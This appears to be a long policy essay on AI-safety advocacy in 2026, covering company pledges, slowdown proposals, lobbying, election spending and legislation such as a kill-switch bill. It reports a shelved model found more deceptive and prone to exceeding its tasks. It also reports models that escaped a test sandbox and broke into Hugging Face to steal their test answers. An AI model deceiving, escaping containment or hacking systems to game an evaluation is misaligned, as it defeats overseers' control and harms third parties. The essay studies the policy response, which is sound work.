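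### What AI companies have signed

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that ControlAI now shows to parliamentarians. This was unusual, since few executives say that their industry could end humanity. But they gave up little by signing, and all three companies went on building more powerful models. Signing may even have improved their standing with recruits and politicians, though some of the signatories had expressed the same fear long before they had products to sell.

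The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a plan for managing severe risks. Each plan was to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

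METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such plans in 2025, which is a majority of the signatories and more than one would expect from a pledge with no penalty. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI's April 2025 plan allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The plan openly acknowledges the problem that competition creates, but it also means that the least careful company can weaken other companies' promises.

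Outsiders have found it easier to check whether companies publish what they promised. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it had honoured the commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used companies' public disclosures to score sixteen of them on an earlier set of promises, made from 2023. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting models against theft, though companies have a good reason to keep some security measures secret.

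Governments asked for these commitments, and it is hard to believe that so many companies would have written safety plans by the same date without the summit. In this sense, outside persuasion worked. But the most important promise, not to build a model that is too dangerous, requires a company to give something up only when it reaches its own threshold.

### Employees

AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so their staff have unusual power. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military AI project called Maven, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days of his dismissal.

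In both episodes, staff credibly threatened to leave over a decision that the company could reverse immediately. The second is also a warning for campaigners, because OpenAI's board existed partly to put the company's mission above profit, and the employees defeated it. Employees who own shares in a company benefit financially from its growth, and could lose a lot of money if AI development paused.

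More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many people who know the technology support such an effort. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up for it, and it did not test their power over their employers, because they addressed the government and did not threaten to stop work.

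### Proposals to slow down

Company heads soon made similar proposals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei, who does not want a general pause, set out the details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his plan, developers would have to assess their models' risks and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

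On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

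The employees' letter came about two months before Amodei's call and may have made it easier for him and the others to speak. But Amodei had warned about AI for years, and a company head who already wants a slowdown has a reason to want one that also binds competitors, since the company would then not have to choose between caution and market share. Such a rule could also burden smaller rivals more, as critics in Washington have suggested.

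By early December 2026, none of these proposals had required any company to give anything up. Anthropic could adopt the 60-to-90-day wait by itself, and OpenAI could publish its first limit and stop at it until others agreed. Either step would be much stronger evidence of conviction than another joint declaration. The companies can fairly answer that acting alone might only hand the lead to someone less careful, but they could promise to start waiting on the day two named competitors do.

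### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made one sacrifice for safety when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

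A company that gives up a flagship release loses sales and time, and OpenAI's competitors had new models that autumn. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, only weeks after the planned release date of the shelved model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases in general.

The reported reason was an internal test, and nothing on the public record connects the decision with a briefing, an investor or a letter. Self-interest could explain much of the decision. Businesses do not want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could face lawsuits if one did serious damage. The safer choice may also have been the better commercial one, but it would not be if the model were obedient and profitable but able to help someone make a weapon.

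Outside pressure may still have contributed earlier, by shaping the standards that the model failed. The Seoul commitments, for example, had required OpenAI to write down when it would withhold a model. To establish this link, a researcher would need drafts or minutes showing why the company chose its tests and thresholds. A persuader who gets a company to adopt a strict standard well before a release may achieve more than one who objects in launch week, after the company has spent the money.

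### Insurers and invented catastrophes

Insurers can make the cost of a disaster matter to a company before it happens, by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. To do so, they have to put a price on events that have never occurred. American insurers already do this for terrorism, because the law requires it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an official request from 2024 that describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Each insurer had to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

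Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar process for advanced AI. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters, who decide what to charge for a risk, would separately estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The two groups would repeat this regularly and give decision-makers a summary. Many scenario exercises have the weakness that the people who write a frightening scenario also decide how likely it is, and keeping the groups separate should prevent this. The researchers expect the process to reduce unjustified alarm as well as complacency, since some scenarios will look implausible once every step is spelled out.

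In the simplest insurance model, events occur at a steady average rate and each causes a random loss. The expected loss per year is

expected loss = events per year × average loss per event.

If underwriters think an AI-assisted attack on a power grid will happen once in a hundred years and cost $20 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An insurer would charge more than that, because it also has to stay solvent in the year the attack happens. If a developer could halve the probability by restricting access to a model, the insurer could offer the developer a discount of up to about $100 million a year. The developer would then have a financial reason to act even if its executives doubted the danger.

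This depends on the developer being liable for the damage, since otherwise it has little to insure. The estimates would also be guesses, because underwriters have no record of such attacks to learn from. Carpenter and colleagues give a mathematical argument for their process but report no trial of it, and the terrorism example shows only that insurers will produce a figure if the government demands one. Even with a good estimate, the premium would reflect only smaller disasters, because no insurer could pay for human extinction and nobody would be left to make a claim. Some precautions against those disasters, such as securing a model against theft, would also reduce the risk of extinction.

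## Constituents, opposing lobbies and incidents

A lawmaker who accepts that AI or an engineered pathogen could end civilisation may still do nothing, because acting takes time and can make enemies. Whether it is worth the trouble can depend on pressure from voters and opposition from a rich industry, and a frightening incident can change the lawmaker's assessment of both within days. Randomised trials show that messages from voters can change how legislators vote on obscure bills. The evidence on industry and incidents is weaker and consists mostly of spending records, counts of meetings and the order of events.

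### Messages from voters

In New Hampshire, supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill sent randomly chosen state legislators about three emails each. Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication, reported in 2009 that the emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an article that encourages readers to contact lawmakers about causes such as AI safety.

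In 2011 Bergan and Rick Cole ran a similar trial by telephone in Michigan, with a health group that wanted a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned each legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm rang voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. Bergan (2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

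The true effects may well be smaller, because small trials tend to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. If 76 percent of Michigan's legislators would have supported the bill without any calls, a trial would need about 157 legislators in each group to detect a rise to 88 percent reliably, by the formula used for ControlAI's briefings. Michigan has only 148 legislators in total, although Bergan and Cole gained some precision by adjusting for their past votes.

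Bergan also warns that the anti-bullying bill got little press coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it. He expects calls to have less effect on well-known, divisive issues. A law on laboratory safety might still resemble the Michigan bill in these respects, but by late 2026 a law on advanced AI did not.

Legislators seem to care who is calling. According to Camp and colleagues, Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Legislators learn from a constituent's call, but not from the group's, that at least one voter cares about a subject they may have thought nobody had noticed.

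### Ten thousand emails

ControlAI also asks the public to write to politicians. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimate that these emails directly produced five to ten signatories. The table compares this with the two trials.

| Campaign | Messages per legislator | Estimated gain | Messages per additional supporter |
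|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | About 3 | 20 points | About 15 |
| Michigan calls | 22, 33 or 65 | 12 points | About 180–540 |
| ControlAI emails | About 15, if spread evenly over all MPs | 5–10 signatures | 1,000–2,000 |

ControlAI's emails look far less productive, but the comparison is rough. The estimate has no control group and leaves out meetings that an email helped to arrange. The requests also differed. The American legislators had to vote on a bill anyway, so a message only had to influence how they voted, whereas MPs can ignore a request to sign a statement, as most do.

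Sending more messages may not help much. In Michigan, 65 calls worked no better than 22, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* summarises research by a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, who argues that emails have become so easy to send that their number is no longer a sign of how much voters care. A campaign would probably do better to find ten people in each of many constituencies, shortly before a vote, than to collect thousands of identical emails from a few cities.

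Finding those people is feasible. In 2019 Britain's main anti-Brexit group ran a trial with 119,362 supporters to see whether mass emails would get them to write to their MPs. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, found that the emails affected how many wrote. This doesn't show that any MP changed position on Brexit.

The issues voters raise may also affect whether lawmakers respond. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Public discussion tended to come before congressional attention to AI when it concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics. This timing is only suggestive evidence of public influence, because the same news story could have prompted both, and the data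 end before ChatGPT. Still, lawmakers may find it easier to respond to a constituent who is worried about work than to one who is worried about extinction.

### Ministers and the AI industry

Advocates also compete with companies for officials' time. Using British government records, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. The technology department, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of them, nearly five a week. They put the ratio of industry to other voices there at 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across the whole government, and none at the technology department.

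These figures don't quite match. With 28 meetings for everyone else, a ratio of 8.7 implies about 244 industry meetings rather than 314, so the evaluators probably used different definitions in different rows of their table. On either figure, industry had far more meetings than everyone else.

The imbalance is harder to interpret. The evaluators acknowledge that they are not comparing like with like, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. The records also omit special advisers and informal contacts, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet AI companies, such as investment and public contracts, and the companies disagree with one another about regulation. The evaluators have ties to ControlAI, but anyone can check their count against the public records.

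A count of meetings doesn't measure influence. In the experiments by Camp and colleagues, lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators, though none of them represented a large company or met a minister. The imbalance in meetings could still affect policy without changing anyone's mind. A minister who hears every week that a rule would drive away investment, and once a year that it would prevent a catastrophe, will know the first argument much better.

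### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, the industry can also reward or punish politicians at elections, mainly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on a race if they don't coordinate with the candidate. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs from two rival networks spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

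Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, and Fortune (2026) puts spending on the race at $27 million. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies on election night, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores without getting a friendlier candidate.

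In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

A widely quoted result, which suggests that the industry failed even more badly, is weak evidence about AI money because it also covers crypto money. The side that crypto and AI money supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November, according to Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). But about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, which also made the largest losing bets. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks'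 direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Win rates are a poor measure of influence. Fairshake, the crypto network on which the AI super PACs modelled themselves, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A loss doesn't prove the money was useless either, because the candidate might have done worse without it.

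The networks may care less about winning a particular seat than about influencing other candidates. Before the Manhattan primary, White said in an interview for Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Election results would not show whether a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign. There is some evidence that the threat did not work well. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported after the June primaries that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were far from silent, and in October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

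Donations can also buy access to politicians without helping anyone win a seat. In Kalla and Broockman's trial, the "donors" who got more meetings with senior people were not wealthy or known to the offices. Kalla and Broockman argue that large donors probably get access even more easily.

### How AI becomes a party issue

If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, advocates may gain a committed ally but lose the other half of the legislature. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this happens by surveying 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and tracing AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four triggers:

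- how people define the problem, for example as racial bias or as competition with China;
- which policy tool they propose, since a task force offends fewer people than a new regulator;
- who supports it, since academics are less likely to provoke a party response than civil rights groups or technology executives;
- which existing policy area it falls into, such as policing or insurance.

The last trigger lets advocates do what the researchers call subsystem shopping. AI touches so many subjects that a sponsor can often pick the one where the parties disagree least. For example, a bill on AI in insurance pricing can go to legislators who already work together on insurance and avoid the fight over policing.

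Only about 2 percent of the legislators approached answered the study's survey. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they cannot show whether the same tactics often failed elsewhere. The laws also date from the early years of AI policy, and the researchers found less room for agreement as proposals became stricter.

Both super PAC networks have an arm for each party, and several proposals on dangerous AI had sponsors from both, so Congress in 2026 is not simply becoming more divided on AI. Loss of control may divide the parties less than bias or policing because neither party is yet closely identified with the issue. That could change quickly if one of them campaigns on a ban.

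### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known account of why governments suddenly act on an issue they have long ignored. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the American government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He describes three largely independent streams. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop and refine proposals. The third is politics, including elections, changes of government and the national mood.

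A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring together a problem, a solution and political support. It usually closes soon afterwards, when officials feel they have dealt with the problem or attention moves on. There is rarely time to develop a solution, so the window benefits advocates who already have one. For instance, the US government had already begun ordering smallpox vaccine when the anthrax letters arrived in 2001.

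Kingdon's account is useful for planning but hard to test, because people tend to recognise a window only after a law has passed, and can explain a failure by saying the window was never open. Checking dates partly solves this, because a proposal that existed before a crisis cannot have been a response to it.

### The July incident and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a restricted test environment while it was testing their hacking ability with some of the usual restrictions reduced. The models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal system, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face said they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords or similar credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered its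 public models. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice the escape.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Date on a draft bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards |
| 13 July | Date on the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
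| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 9 September | OpenAI urges congressional offices to pass AI safety legislation |

The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful AI systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after a serious incident, such as a system evading shutdown or acting in a way that leads to at least ten deaths. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that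 cost at least $100 million in computing to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) points out that the draft bill predates Hugging Face's disclosure by three days. News reports often presented the bill as a response to the escape, and its sponsors cited the incident when they announced it. Unless the sponsors had private warning, the escape cannot explain why they wrote the bill, though it may explain why the bill got so much attention.

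An earlier event could have prompted the draft. Lieu also cited the government's recent restrictions on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for which officials had used an export law that did not suit the purpose. In June, Moran had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents. On 23 July a separate group of six House members proposed independent security audits for powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). They probably did not design a system of accredited auditors in the two days after OpenAI's announcement.

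Advocates contributed to the bill's launch, but it is unclear what part they played in its origin. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, and lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters. ControlAI's endorsement doesn't show that it persuaded Lieu to sponsor the bill, and he probably needed little persuading because he had already signed a statement on extinction from AI.

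British advocates were less lucky with their timing. Five weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, the amendment on shutdown powers that ControlAI helped draft had failed to get a Commons vote.

### After the escape

The proposed ban on superintelligence has a stronger link to the incident. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the escape and other cases of companies losing control of their systems. The bill would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban, and individuals who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

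Sanders's draft bill in March had already cited warnings of catastrophe from AI. In October 2025 a public letter had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, signed by people ranging from computer scientists to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was available and Sanders was looking for a way to restrain the industry. The summer's incidents made it easier to explain why he wanted to go further.

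In the Senate, a resignation may have mattered more than the escape. In September, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. This testimony is anonymous, but it shows why events and advocacy are hard to separate, since Coxon's resignation was both news and an attempt to persuade.

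OpenAI's public position changed too. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The incident had embarrassed OpenAI, which gave it a good reason to appear responsible. A national law could also spare it fifty sets of state rules, which is a goal of the network that Brockman helps to fund. The change may be sincere, but that would be easier to judge if the company supported a specific bill that restricted its own work.

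Ahmed reported on 30 July that Britain's new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. In Kingdon's account, changes of government open policy windows, so the appointment could have happened without the escape or ControlAI. Even a dramatic event needs people to draw attention to it. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who campaigns with ControlAI, complained that she had to scroll a long way through the news to find any report of the incident.

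By early December neither the Kill Switch Act nor the American ban appeared to have become law. The incident had been followed by more proposals and more serious negotiations, but officials could still let the opportunity pass. California passed two AI safety laws after the incident, on independent assessments and auditors. Neither requires a kill switch, a requirement the governor had rejected as part of a broader bill two years earlier.

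### Dividing the credit

It is tempting to ask what share of the credit belongs to advocates and what share to events, but the question may have no single answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a law passing within a year is as follows:

| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| No groundwork | 2% | 6% |
| Groundwork | 4% | 20% |

Groundwork adds 14 percentage points to the chance if an incident occurs, and an incident adds 16 if groundwork exists. These gains sum to 30 points, but the chance rises by only 18, from 2 to 20 percent, because most of the increase requires both and is counted in each gain. An advocate and a sceptic could therefore each correctly credit most of the increase to the cause they favour.

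The same figures show when groundwork is worth paying for. If q is the probability of an incident, then

expected gain from groundwork = 2(1 − q) + 14q percentage points.

With a one in four chance of an incident, the gain is 5 points, mostly from the year in which an incident occurs. A funder who judged the work after a year without an incident would see almost no benefit.

The dates from 2026 support a modest version of this argument. Lawmakers had a shutdown bill ready when the escape became public and could present it within two days. The dates do not show that briefings or campaigns led them to prepare it, or that it will do better than a bill written afterwards.

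ControlAI's records of its congressional briefings could provide a better test. A researcher could compare how support for bills on the loss of control of AI changed in the briefed offices and in the rest:

effect = (briefed after July − briefed before) − (others after July − others before).

If support rose from 5 to 25 percent in briefed offices and from 4 to 14 percent elsewhere, the estimate would be 10 points. This would be too high if offices that agreed to a briefing were already more likely to react to the incident, as they may have been. A fairer comparison would be between offices first briefed in the weeks before 16 July and offices that had by that date booked a first briefing for the weeks after. Both groups had accepted the invitation, but only the first had heard the argument when the news broke. The comparison would have to stop when the second group's briefings began, so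 it could measure early statements and co-sponsorships but not final votes.
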